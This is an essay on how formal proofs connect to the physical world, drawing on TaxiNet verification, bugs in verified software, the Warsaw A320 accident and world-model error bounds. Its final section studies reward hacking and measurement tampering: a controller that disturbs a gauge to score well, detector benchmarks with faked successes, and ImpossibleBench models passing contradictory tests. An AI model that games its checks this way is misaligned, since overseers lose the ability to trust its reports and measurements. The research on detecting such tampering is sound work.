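Since designations can't be perfect, Jackson advises using few of them and choosing things that people can recognise reliably. "Flight" is a poor basic term for an airline's software, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight or whether two planes can fly the same one. The take-off and landing of a particular plane are much better, and one can define a trip in terms of them. For the tanks, a designation might be "*x*ᵢ is the absolute pressure, in bar, of the gas in the vessel with serial number such-and-such". A technician could use this to find the vessel and discover that a claim about *x*₂ was false.

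Jackson also says that when a document lacks designations, readers guess the meaning of each term and test the guess against the document's own assertions. If an assertion looks false, they adjust the meaning instead of challenging the assertion. In effect, they are looking for an interpretation that makes the theory true, and by the first premise of Putnam's argument any consistent theory has one. As a result, nobody checks the facts. Jackson cites the misleading valve indicator at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a mistake that a clear designation would have made harder to make.

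This partly supports the skeptics. Engineers have long accepted that the formal text doesn't determine its own meaning, and they have a working practice for supplying that meaning. But the practice relies on readers who already understand English and can recognise a vessel.

### A case from aviation

Boeing has developed an experimental system that uses a camera to guide aeroplanes along taxiways. A neural network called TaxiNet takes each image and estimates the *cross-track error*, which is the plane's distance in metres from the centre line, and the *heading error*, which is its angle to that line. A controller steers according to the estimates. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses the whole loop for two safety properties: the plane should never be more than 8 metres from the centre line or point more than 35 degrees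 away from it.

Both properties concern where the plane actually is, so the verifier needs a model of how the camera and network respond to each position. No one can write an equation for every image of a taxiway in every kind of light. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a single table of probabilities, which they call α. They sorted positions into five bands and headings into three (straight, left and right), ran 11,108 images with known positions through TaxiNet, and counted the results. The plane was pointing straight in 7,035 of the images, and TaxiNet classed 4,748 of these as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right. In α, the probability that TaxiNet recognises a straight heading is therefore 4,748/7,035, or 0.675. Together with simple rules for the controller and the plane, α yields a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend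 only on the current one. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

The probability of one short path to failure can be calculated by hand from the published model. The plane starts on the centre line, pointing straight. With probability 0.842 × 0.304, or about 0.26, TaxiNet gets the position right but misclassifies the heading as left, so the controller steers right. The plane is now to the right of the line and pointing right. If TaxiNet next places it on the line (probability 0.339) and again misclassifies the heading as left (0.107), the controller steers further right and the heading exceeds the limit. The probability of the whole sequence is just under one in a hundred. This figure comes from a coarse model in which one turn moves the plane by a whole band, and a real taxiing plane would have more chances to correct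 itself.

The model can also include safeguards. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a run-time check that rejects an image and takes another reading if the network's internal activity matches patterns associated with past errors. About 82 per cent of the images passed. Among those, the probability of recognising a straight heading rose to 0.727, and the calculated risk of failure fell.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that the results assume the distribution of images stays the same over time and the test images are independent, representative samples from it. They also treat the position attached to each test image as correct. These position labels connect "cross-track error" to an actual taxiway, because α compares the network's estimates only with them.

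Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much the assumption about images matters. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network's accuracy on heading was 91.25 per cent for the bright images and 53.87 per cent for the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of leaving the safe region over 40 steps, for a plane that very probably starts on the centre line and pointing straight:

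| Lighting | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Both kinds of image pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is correct if bright and dark images arrive at random in the same proportions as in the data. But a real taxiway stays dark for hours, and during that time the pooled figure would badly understate the risk.

### Other models of the camera

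Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a similar taxiing problem and obtained a proof, whereas the TaxiNet analysis gave a probability. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images, to draw the runway as a wing camera would show it from any given position and heading. Two extra inputs accounted for other variation, such as where the plane was relative to the dashes of the centre line. They joined this generator to the controller to get a single network from positions to steering commands, which existing verifiers could analyse. They proved that a plane starting anywhere between the runway's edges, which were 10 metres from its centre, with a heading error below 10 degrees, would reach a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there.

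That proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and the generator was trained on flight-simulator images of a single 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues also restricted the two extra inputs to values between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the original range. They measured how much the generator missed by calculating the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could produce. This compares the generator only with the simulator, so showing that the simulator matches a real airport needs separate evidence.

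The extra inputs to a GAN have no direct physical meaning, so it is hard to tell which conditions a proof that relies on one covers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replaced them with physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. A proof about the model then covers conditions that a person could recognise at the roadside, much as Jackson recommended for basic terms. Their image model matched unseen frames better than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. Their verification procedure settled every case in an emergency-braking benchmark that used a GAN, where the best earlier verifier had left 38 per cent of the starting states undecided. On a harder version with colour images, using their own image model, it settled over 80 per cent. They say the guarantee holds for the real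 system only "to the extent that this model is faithful".

A proof can also do without a detailed model of perception. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes that TaxiNet's estimates could be arbitrarily wrong and works out what perception would have to get right for the plane to remain safe. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) needs only a bound on the perception error, like the 0.1 bar in the tank proof. The bound has to come from data, because a hand-picked figure gives no formal guarantee.

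The assumptions that limit these results are all factual ones about lighting, simulators, sample sizes and the size of errors, and researchers could test them with more or better data. None of this work needed a theory of what "cross-track error" refers to, since people could resolve any dispute with a tape measure and a painted line. This is good evidence for the skeptics, at least for quantities that people already know how to measure.

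### What reinterpretation does to a valve

The skeptics also have an argument that doesn't depend on data quality. Suppose someone adopts the relabelled interpretation, on which "High" applies to the second vessel whenever the first is at 7.5 bar or above. This changes nothing physical in the plant. The cable from the first vessel still runs to the same terminal, the same voltage still triggers the same circuit, and the relief valve still opens at the same pressure.

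Whether a tank bursts depends on the gas, the steel, the valves and the electrical behaviour of the controller. Reinterpreting the symbols changes none of these, so it can't affect whether the tank bursts. The same is true of a learned controller. TaxiNet's weights, for example, turn an image into the same estimates whatever "cross-track error" denotes.

An instruction to vent T1 first can lead to the wrong vessel being vented only if the output for T1 runs to the wrong valve, or if a person misreads the label and turns the wrong handle. These are ordinary faults that a test would reveal, so the harm they cause doesn't support the logical worry about reference. If a supposed mistake about reference would never show up in any test, because the same valves open at the same pressures in every possible situation, then it doesn't affect anyone near the tanks.

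This is hard to fault as an argument about behaviour, but the device would behave the same way if nobody had proved anything about it. The owner wanted the proof as a reason to believe that the pressure *p* stays at or below 8 bar in situations that nobody has tried. The verifier proves that *x* stays at or below 8, so the owner also needs the premise that *x* stands for *p*. The argument about the valve can't provide that premise, because reinterpretation leaves the valve's behaviour unchanged whether or not the premise is true.

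For example, many instruments report *gauge* pressure, which is absolute pressure minus atmospheric pressure (about 1 bar). Suppose the steel can withstand 8 bar absolute and the designers mean *x* to be absolute pressure, but the supplier delivers gauge sensors. The third premise is then false on the designers' interpretation, because *s* and *x* differ by about 1 bar. But all three premises are true of gauge pressure. Since the proof is valid, its conclusion is also true of gauge pressure, which allows the absolute pressure to approach 9 bar. The relief valve opens at the same physical pressure on either interpretation, and that pressure is too high for the steel.

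Skeptics can fairly answer that a good designation and one calibration test would have caught this. That answer relies on the chain of links from the symbol to the physical equipment, which gives a reason to believe that the proof is about the right quantity. The observation that reinterpreting the symbols doesn't change the valve provides no such reason, and it applies only once the device is built. During design, people order parts according to how they read the specification, so a purchasing clerk who takes "8 bar" to mean gauge pressure will change what the finished device does.

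Even with the right sensors, a calibration test covers only the pressures and conditions that the technician tried. Confidence that *x*₂ will still match *p*₂ in a fire depends on general knowledge of gases and sensors, and on a shared understanding of the word "pressure" in the designation. Jackson concluded that, for requirements of every kind, a claim that a system will meet them can be no more accurate than the mapping from formal terms to the world.

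## When specified and verified systems failed, what was wrong?

If formal terms often came adrift from what their authors meant, the history of failures in specified and verified systems should contain signs of it. At the chemical plant, a tank could burst despite a valid proof because of:

- a *false assumption*, such as the premise that the relief valve opens on command when residue has jammed it;
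- a *badly chosen definition*, such as a rule that limits the average pressure of the three tanks to 8 bar, which allows one tank to reach 12 while the others stay at 5;
- a *symbol with an unintended meaning*, such as an *x* whose premises are all true of gauge pressure when the owner needed them to be true of absolute pressure.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay in agreement even when some crash or messages are lost. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied three such systems whose developers had written machine-checked proofs for them. IronFleet and Verdi keep identical copies of a service on several servers. Chapar stores data under a weaker guarantee, roughly that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. The researchers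 read the code and specifications, ran the systems on a deliberately unreliable network and file system, and checked whether known bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. Most were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system.

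| Where the bug lay | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Distributed protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 11 shim bugs came from a mismatch between what the verified code required of its surroundings and what it got. Verdi's developers assumed that a single read from the network would return a whole request, but the network can deliver a request in pieces, and a fragment crashed the server. Chapar used an algorithm designed for a reliable network over a connection that can lose or duplicate packets, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Another of Verdi's bugs was in code generated from the proof. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of memory, a possibility the proof did not account for.

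The bugs in the tools were more alarming, because they could make a failed proof look like a successful one. In IronFleet, the prover crashed because the package contained the wrong library files. The build program stopped reading the verifier's output at the summary line, so it missed the later crash message and reported any program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood.

One of the two specification bugs involved the technical term "linearizable", which means roughly that a server behaves like a single machine handling one request at a time. IronFleet's developers set out to prove that their server was linearizable, but their specification allowed it to carry out the same request twice. The server did filter out duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers answered that linearizability,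 as they understood it, did not rule out duplicates. The other bug was in a test program for Chapar. The program should have checked that anyone who saw a post announcing a photo could also see the photo, but it checked the post a second time instead, so the check always passed.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs, so finding none in the three verified systems is impressive. They also sampled 555 bugs from a year of reports on four widely used unverified systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since a verified component can violate its proved property only if the programmers make a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it. But they caution that three research prototypes are a small sample, and that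 they may have undercounted faults elsewhere because they focused on source code and specifications.

### Verified software in 2026

More recent reports show a similar pattern, although wrong specifications are more prominent. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two of Cryspen's cryptographic libraries, which have machine-checked proofs for parts of their code. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

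Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, also places most bugs outside the proofs. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), he writes that over nine years of HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux, the team twice found errors in the specifications, while users more commonly found errors in short pieces of unverified C code. He added that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of the newer library, libcrux. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, responded with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which reports three bugs in that code and refers to Cryspen as CE Labs. The two companies were in open dispute, but one of the errors is simple enough for anyone to check.

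It concerns ML-KEM, a US standard for key exchange that should resist quantum computers. One step multiplies a number *x* by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round a quotient, a programmer adds half the divisor before dividing, then discards the remainder. The formal specification added 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down. That is correct for the reverse step, which divides by 3329, but here the divisor is 2ᵈ. With *d* = 1 and *x* = 1, the answer should be 1665, but the specification gives 2496.

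The program was correct, so an attempt to prove that it met this specification would have failed and exposed the error. But the default build settings accepted the relevant module without checking its proof. The same kind of setting hid a false lemma that each of a set of 12-bit numbers would fit in a single bit. The lemma had been copied from a neighbouring function.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which an AI agent attacked lean-zip, a file-compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In more than 105 million runs on hostile inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. It found a crash in the part that reads archive headers, about which nobody had proved anything, and a serious fault in the software that runs every Lean program. To reserve space for *n* bytes,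 that software added 24 to *n*. When *n* was close to the largest number the machine could hold, the sum wrapped round to about 23, and the program then tried to write an enormous file into a tiny space. The proof had assumed that the underlying software would do this arithmetic correctly.

The verifier can also be wrong. In July 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used language for machine-checked proofs, fixed a fault that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement past the core checker, as a release note from Lean (2026) explains. A September note from Lean (2026) lists three more such faults, which the developers fixed after adversarial testing with AI uncovered them.

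Specifications look worse under direct audit. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents can build verified software, includes an audit in which agents try to prove that a correct program violates a specification, that no program can satisfy it, or that it conflicts with another specification. The audit found 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 tasks. The most common defect was a missing condition on which inputs the specification applied to. This method catches specifications that require too much, but it would miss IronFleet's, which required too little and which the program satisfied.

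Engineers can find a specification that is too weak by damaging the program on purpose and checking whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues automated this for IronFleet by deleting or altering code at random. Their tool needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to disable the duplicate filter in a way that still passed verification.

Another safeguard is to use two independent checkers. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the output of untrusted solvers, and using two for each file format turned silent errors into visible disagreements. But if both checkers follow the same mistaken specification, they will agree, so the paper concludes that specifications are the remaining risk. *Pre-QED* (2026) avoids writing a new specification by taking an existing test program as the definition of correct behaviour,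 then proves that the program runs safely on every input under 64 megabytes. People still have to trust that the theorem captures what they meant by "correct" and that the formal model of the processor and operating system matches the real ones.

### When is an aircraft on the ground?

The Warsaw landing accident of 1993 involved a specification rather than a proof, and the phrase at issue was one that everybody understood. An Airbus A320 must not open its ground spoilers, the panels that destroy the lift of the wings, while it is flying. The designers therefore had to tell the aircraft's computers when it was on the ground. The official Polish report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), gives the conditions they chose:

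- The ground spoilers open if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels of both main gears are turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h).
- The engines' thrust reversers work only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- The wheel brakes have their own condition, which depends on wheel speed at both gears.

On 14 September a Lufthansa A320 with 70 people on board approached Warsaw as a weather front was crossing the airport. Other pilots had reported wind shear, a sudden change in wind, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as the airline's manual allowed. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10. The pilot banked to the right to counter a crosswind.

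| Time | Distance along the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | Right main gear touches down at a ground speed of 170 knots |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | Left main gear registers contact at 154 knots |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully open |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Reversers reach full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the end of the runway at 72 knots |

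For nine seconds the aircraft rolled along the runway without satisfying the conditions for being on the ground. The wings were still carrying too much of its weight for both shock absorbers to compress, and the left wheels hadn't reached the required speed. The wheel brakes started working only about four seconds after the left gear registered contact, and water on the runway then reduced the wheels' grip. The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

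Nothing in the report suggests that the sensors were faulty or that the computers departed from their specification. The investigators named the crew's decisions as the main cause, because the pilots ignored signs of the tailwind and could still have broken off the landing. The contributing factors they listed were the design of the braking systems, which the crew could not override, and poor information in the manual about landing distances.

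The designers' definition worked for an ordinary landing, in which the weight settles on both main gears within moments. It failed when the aircraft came down fast and on one side. Explaining this doesn't require a philosophical account of reference, since anyone watching would have agreed that the plane was on the runway. But the software checked load and wheel speed, and in exactly the weather where braking matters most, a plane can touch the runway without passing those checks.

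### Can a world model be accurate enough?

These systems are simple compared with the ones that guaranteed safe AI is supposed to cover. Critics argue that the hardest part of the programme lies outside the proof, because a proof is about a system of symbols and biology has no complete set of symbolic rules for a cell, let alone a person. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered faults in the program, not the landing as a whole.

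Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a popular software-testing library, makes a similar objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that when you divide the problem into a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would prefer people to spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why. His objection resembles the relocation view, but it concerns the burden of evidence, and he isn't suggesting that the model's symbols lack a definite meaning.

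Dalrymple and colleagues' general answer is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and this applies to threat modelling as well. Formal methods are then not alone in depending on such assumptions, though this doesn't show that any particular model is accurate. Fonseca and colleagues' study of distributed systems somewhat supports the further claim that explicit assumptions are useful. Once they knew what the verified code required of its surroundings, they could build tests for those requirements, and their toolkit detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

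Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible if the danger is real, because an AI system that could take control from people would need good predictions to carry out complicated plans reliably. This argument is less convincing because the system's predictions might be accurate but impossible for anyone else to read. The system also needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety guarantee has to hold for every plan it might try.

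To predict what a system will do, one needs to know its initial conditions as well as the laws it follows. Since physics alone can't supply these conditions, Dalrymple and colleagues propose to infer them from data, allowing generously for uncertainty. Critics answer that collecting such data is often the hardest part of modelling. In 2024, for example, researchers published a map of about one-millionth of a human brain that took up 1.4 petabytes.

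Some properties need far less data, however. The tank proof works for any arrangement of gas molecules, provided the pressure starts at or below 7.8 bar, because its premises bound how fast the pressure can change without predicting its exact course. A model of a person can likewise list a range of possible actions instead of predicting one, and the specification can require the system to be safe whichever action the person takes. But if the range is very wide, there may be no useful action that the verifier can approve.

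How hard it is to verify a DNA synthesis machine depends on the property to be proved. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that synthesis machines should have to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, suggest the narrower goal of a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the rule is a list of forbidden sequences, the machine can compare each order with the list, and the proof needs no model of the human body.

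This is a good reply to the objection about biology, but the list now has to include everything that the word "dangerous" was supposed to cover. A harmful sequence that isn't on the list will pass. Narrowing a property like this reduces the risk of a false assumption but increases the risk of a badly chosen definition. The A320's designers also replaced a broad idea with something easy to measure.

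Critics also object that even a perfect proof about a design doesn't show that a particular machine was built to that design. This is close to the logician's worry that the tank proof might be about a test rig, but inspectors can reduce this version of the problem by opening the machine, comparing its parts with the drawings and sealing it against tampering. Such inspection is expensive and never complete, but the proof can't replace it.

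### How small the error has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues' most direct reply is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. If the model's chance of error is at most ε at each of *n* steps, their bound is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the guarantee weakens exponentially as *n* grows.

At the plant, one step is a second, and 10,000 steps take about two hours and 47 minutes.

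| Chance of error per second (ε) | 10,000 seconds | One day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.0002 |
| 0.00001 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

A model that is right 99.99 per cent of the time at each step therefore gives an assurance of only 0.37 over 10,000 steps. For an assurance of 0.99, the error rate per step, ε, has to be about one in a million over the same 10,000 steps, and about 3 in 10 billion over a full year.

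These figures are lower limits, and the true chance of safety may be much higher. An error in the model often does no harm. Errors also tend to cluster. A valve that stays jammed for hours can cause a thousand wrong predictions in one afternoon and leave other afternoons unaffected. But the formula requires that the chance of error stay below ε after any run of successes. If we know only that each second, taken by itself, has an error probability of at most 0.0001, the guarantee over 10,000 seconds falls to zero, because in the worst case no such period contains more than one error.

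It is also hard to show that ε is small enough. As a rule of thumb, if *N* independent trials produce no errors, one can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/*N*. Showing that ε is below one in a million would take three million seconds without an error, or about 35 days. Showing the lower rate needed for a year at 0.99 would take roughly 300 years. Engineers can shorten this by testing many plants at once or by using physical theory to rule out some errors, but even a large number of readings from a month of calm weather provides little evidence about fires.

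No value of ε accounts for a badly chosen definition. If the specification limits the average pressure of the three tanks, the model can be right at every step while one of them bursts. Similarly, the A320's conditions would not have added to ε at Warsaw if the model had described load and wheel speed correctly.

### Watching for a failing model

A *runtime monitor* checks a proof's assumptions while the system runs. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether road conditions still fit the world model. If the conditions are about to stop fitting, a backup system takes over, with a smaller safety specification and weaker assumptions about the environment.

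For the tanks, a monitor can use the premises directly. While the inlet is closed and the relief valve is open, *x* should fall. Since the reading *s* is always within 0.1 bar of *x*, *s* can't rise by 0.2 bar or more in that time unless a premise is false. Suppose the valve jams at 7.5 bar, the inlet leaks and the pressure climbs by 0.02 bar a second. With an accurate sensor, *s* reaches 7.7 bar after ten seconds and the monitor raises an alarm, fifteen seconds before the pressure reaches 8 bar. If the pressure climbs by 0.2 bar a second, the alarm comes only a second and a half before. A monitor that compared each reading only with the previous one would miss the slow leak.

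A monitor protects the tank if the fault shows up in the readings and a backup can act before the pressure gets too high. Corrupted readings could make the monitor fail, whether the corruption is deliberate or not. The monitor also needs something safe to switch to, which is easier to provide at a plant that can shut down than in an aircraft at 170 knots.

The flight recorder from Warsaw contained a warning of this sort. From the moment the right gear touched down, the radio altimeter read zero, apart from a single reading of two feet, while the braking systems remained locked as if the plane were in the air. A monitor that compared the two could have detected the conflict, but it would have helped only if the designers had also decided how to respond, for example by letting the crew override the lock.

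### What the record can show

Fonseca and colleagues, Kobeissi and the lean-zip test together report 31 faults. Twenty-two were in the unverified layers around the proofs, five were in specifications, three were in verification tools, and one was a false lemma that nobody had checked. These proportions depend heavily on where people looked, as *Vero*'s 38 defective specifications show. None of these investigators reported a case in which a theory was entirely true, but of something other than what it was meant to describe.

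*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes what is probably the closest case on record, a fault the firm found in Lean. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. When the function was asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, its logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole original string. One name therefore stood for two different functions. Lean also has an optional feature that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. Trail of Bits could use this feature to prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, a contradiction from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

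The error came from the false assumption that the compiled function matched the logical one. Lean lists that assumption when a user asks what a proof depends on, and its developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Although a symbol seems to have taken on an unintended meaning here, this isn't an unintended interpretation in the logicians' sense, because no interpretation can make a contradiction true.

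| Case | What was wrong | Most natural label |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi and partial requests | The network delivers messages in pieces | False assumption |
| lean-zip and huge files | The Lean runtime's addition wraps round | False assumption |
| IronFleet and duplicates | The specification allows a request to run twice | Badly chosen definition |
| Rounding in ML-KEM | The specification contains the wrong constant | Badly chosen definition |
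| Warsaw | Load and wheel speed stand in for contact with the runway | Badly chosen definition |
| Lean's string function | One name has two meanings | False assumption, or a symbol with an unintended meaning |

The labels in the table are less certain than they look. If "on the ground" is only shorthand for the conditions about load and wheel speed, the A320's specification contained no false statement but used the wrong conditions. If it means what pilots mean by it, the specification falsely assumed that an aircraft is on the ground only when those conditions hold. One could also say that the designers believed they were writing about contact with the runway, but their symbol stood for something else. All three descriptions fit the same nine seconds, and under any of them, the remedy is to change the conditions or give the crew an override.

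Investigators want to know what to repair, so they sort faults by component or by the decision that led to them. The Polish report has findings about the crew, the aircraft, the manuals and the weather service, and Fonseca and colleagues sorted bugs by where they occurred in the software. Neither source has a category for a symbol that stood for the wrong thing. If such a mistake caused an accident, investigators would probably write, accurately, that somebody had fitted the wrong sensor or used the wrong variable. The absence of mistakes about meaning from the record is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

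A pure relabelling changes nothing physical, so it could never appear in an accident report. The record does support a more limited claim in the skeptics' favour. In every case here, people could say what had gone wrong in ordinary engineering terms, without first settling a theory of reference. But they were dealing with packets, rounding rules and shock absorbers, whose intended behaviour they could look up or measure. None of the faults involved a concept that a neural network had learned from examples.

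## What if the sensors report a safe state that does not exist?

The faults in Verdi and in the A320's braking logic helped nobody, but a falsely low pressure reading can raise the score of a controller trained to keep readings low. The rate at which gauges break by accident is therefore a poor guide to how often the readings will be wrong.

### Two rules that look alike

Compare two rules for the tanks:

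- The pressure *p* never exceeds 8 bar.
- The reading *s* never exceeds 8 bar.

While the sensors work, a tank that meets the rule about actual pressure also meets the rule about the gauge reading, and vice versa, to within 0.1 bar. Venting the tank in time satisfies both rules. Interfering with the gauge so that it shows 6 bar satisfies only the rule about the reading, and the steel still has to withstand whatever pressure the gas reaches.

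The plant's owner wants the first rule. But training needs a score that a computer can calculate, and the computer gets information about *p* only through instruments. Suppose the score drops by 100 points for every second that *s* is above 8, and by 5 points for every second of venting, which wastes gas. Unless the controller acts, T2 will spend 20 seconds above 8 bar. Doing nothing would lose 2,000 points, venting for 20 seconds would lose 100, and disturbing the gauge would lose none. If the controller tries all three, training will reinforce the third. Without the penalty for venting, venting and disturbing the gauge would tie. Writing "pressure" instead of "reading" in the requirements would not help as long as the program still calculates the score from *s*.

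Developers who train coding models face the same problem when they use software tests as the reward. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that such a reward only partly specifies the goal, so training reinforces any behaviour that earns it, including behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose. Checking the finished system has the same weakness, because an inspector who sees only the log of readings will pass both a controller that vents and one that disturbs the gauge.

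A proof that limits the true pressure *x* instead of the gauge reading *s* gives some protection, but it assumes that the two stay within 0.1 bar of each other. That is reasonable if the controller can only move valves and no valve affects the gauge's accuracy. If one of the controller's outputs can affect the gauge's accuracy, the assumption may be false, and the verifier can rule out tampering only if the world model describes that effect. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. This is difficult when the system may find effects that its designers didn't think of.

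### An early test of detection

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a detector could recognise tampering when every measurement looks good. They built four text datasets, each with several measurements of one outcome.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Fake success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a "diamond" object in a list | Checks of the list's shine, hardness and printed contents | The diamond is gone but all three checks pass |
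| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by telephone and in the accounts | The AI misses the target and misleads the auditor |
| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text has three matching properties | Other edits produce similar properties |
| Function correctness | A function does what its description asks | Five to ten software tests | The function is wrong but passes every test |

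The researchers constructed these discrepancies themselves, so no AI system had learned to tamper. Each dataset had a trusted part, in which the measurements always matched the outcome, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes didn't. The detectors were trained without the true outcomes for the untrusted part. Their score was the probability of ranking a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

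Most of the methods began with a language model trained to predict the measurements, including the false ones. Such a model may have to keep track of the diamond to make these predictions, so the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input, to extract that information. The most successful probe learned to separate trusted cases from cases in which the measurements disagreed, for instance when the hardness check passed but the printed contents showed no diamond. Such disagreement suggests that something has interfered. The researchers then applied the probe to cases in which every measurement was good. Another probe looked for successes unlike the trusted ones, on the theory that fake successes would look stranger than real ones.

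In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) report that the disagreement-based probe scored 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories in 2023. When they reran it, it scored 0.985 and 0.961, a difference they suspect came from random variation in training. On text properties, the probe beat simple baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true outcomes. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues note that in the last two datasets, failed attempts at tampering never leave strong evidence behind, since a function that passes four tests out of five, for example, is probably just wrong.

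The probe's performance collapsed when the researchers added a note to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. They think the probe may have learned to detect whether an overseer would find such evidence rather than whether tampering occurred, since the two coincide in the cases used to train it.

Roger and colleagues still expect this problem to be easier than eliciting latent knowledge in general, which means getting a model to report information it has when people can't check the answer. One reason is that failed tampering tends to leave traces. If a system disturbs only one of two cameras, the pictures conflict, whereas a failure without tampering shows up on both. The other reason is that a real success gives all the measurements a common cause. If the diamond is in the vault, its presence explains why every check passes. If the checks all pass without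 it, their agreement must have some other explanation, and a model that predicts the checks may compute its predictions in a detectably different way.

Both arguments require several measurements, or one detailed measurement such as a video. Roger and colleagues call their view speculative, and they tested detection only on fixed data, without training any system to avoid the detector. Looking for traces also can't distinguish a system that disturbs the sensors from one that defends them against an intruder.

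### What later work has measured

A capable system might never make a failed attempt that a probe could learn from. Daniels and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need failed attempts. It trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted data and to disagree confidently about some of the untrusted data, in the hope that one will follow the outcome and the other the measurements. The method came within about 0.01 of the best score on the diamonds. It was further behind on the stories, but still well ahead of the simple baselines.

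*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a perfect score for a probe that recovered a secret from a language model's internal numbers. But training the probe required labelled examples of deception, which may not be available for a system that has not yet been caught deceiving anyone. The prompt also contained the secret, so the probe may only have found a stored copy, whereas the tank controller is never given the true pressure.

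Models that satisfy a check without doing the task are now well documented. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered software tests to contradict the written description of the task, so a program could pass only by violating the description, which the models were told to follow. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one set based on real software projects, but 2.9 per cent in a set of shorter programming problems. Language models used as monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the false passes on the shorter problems and 42 to 65 per cent on the software projects.

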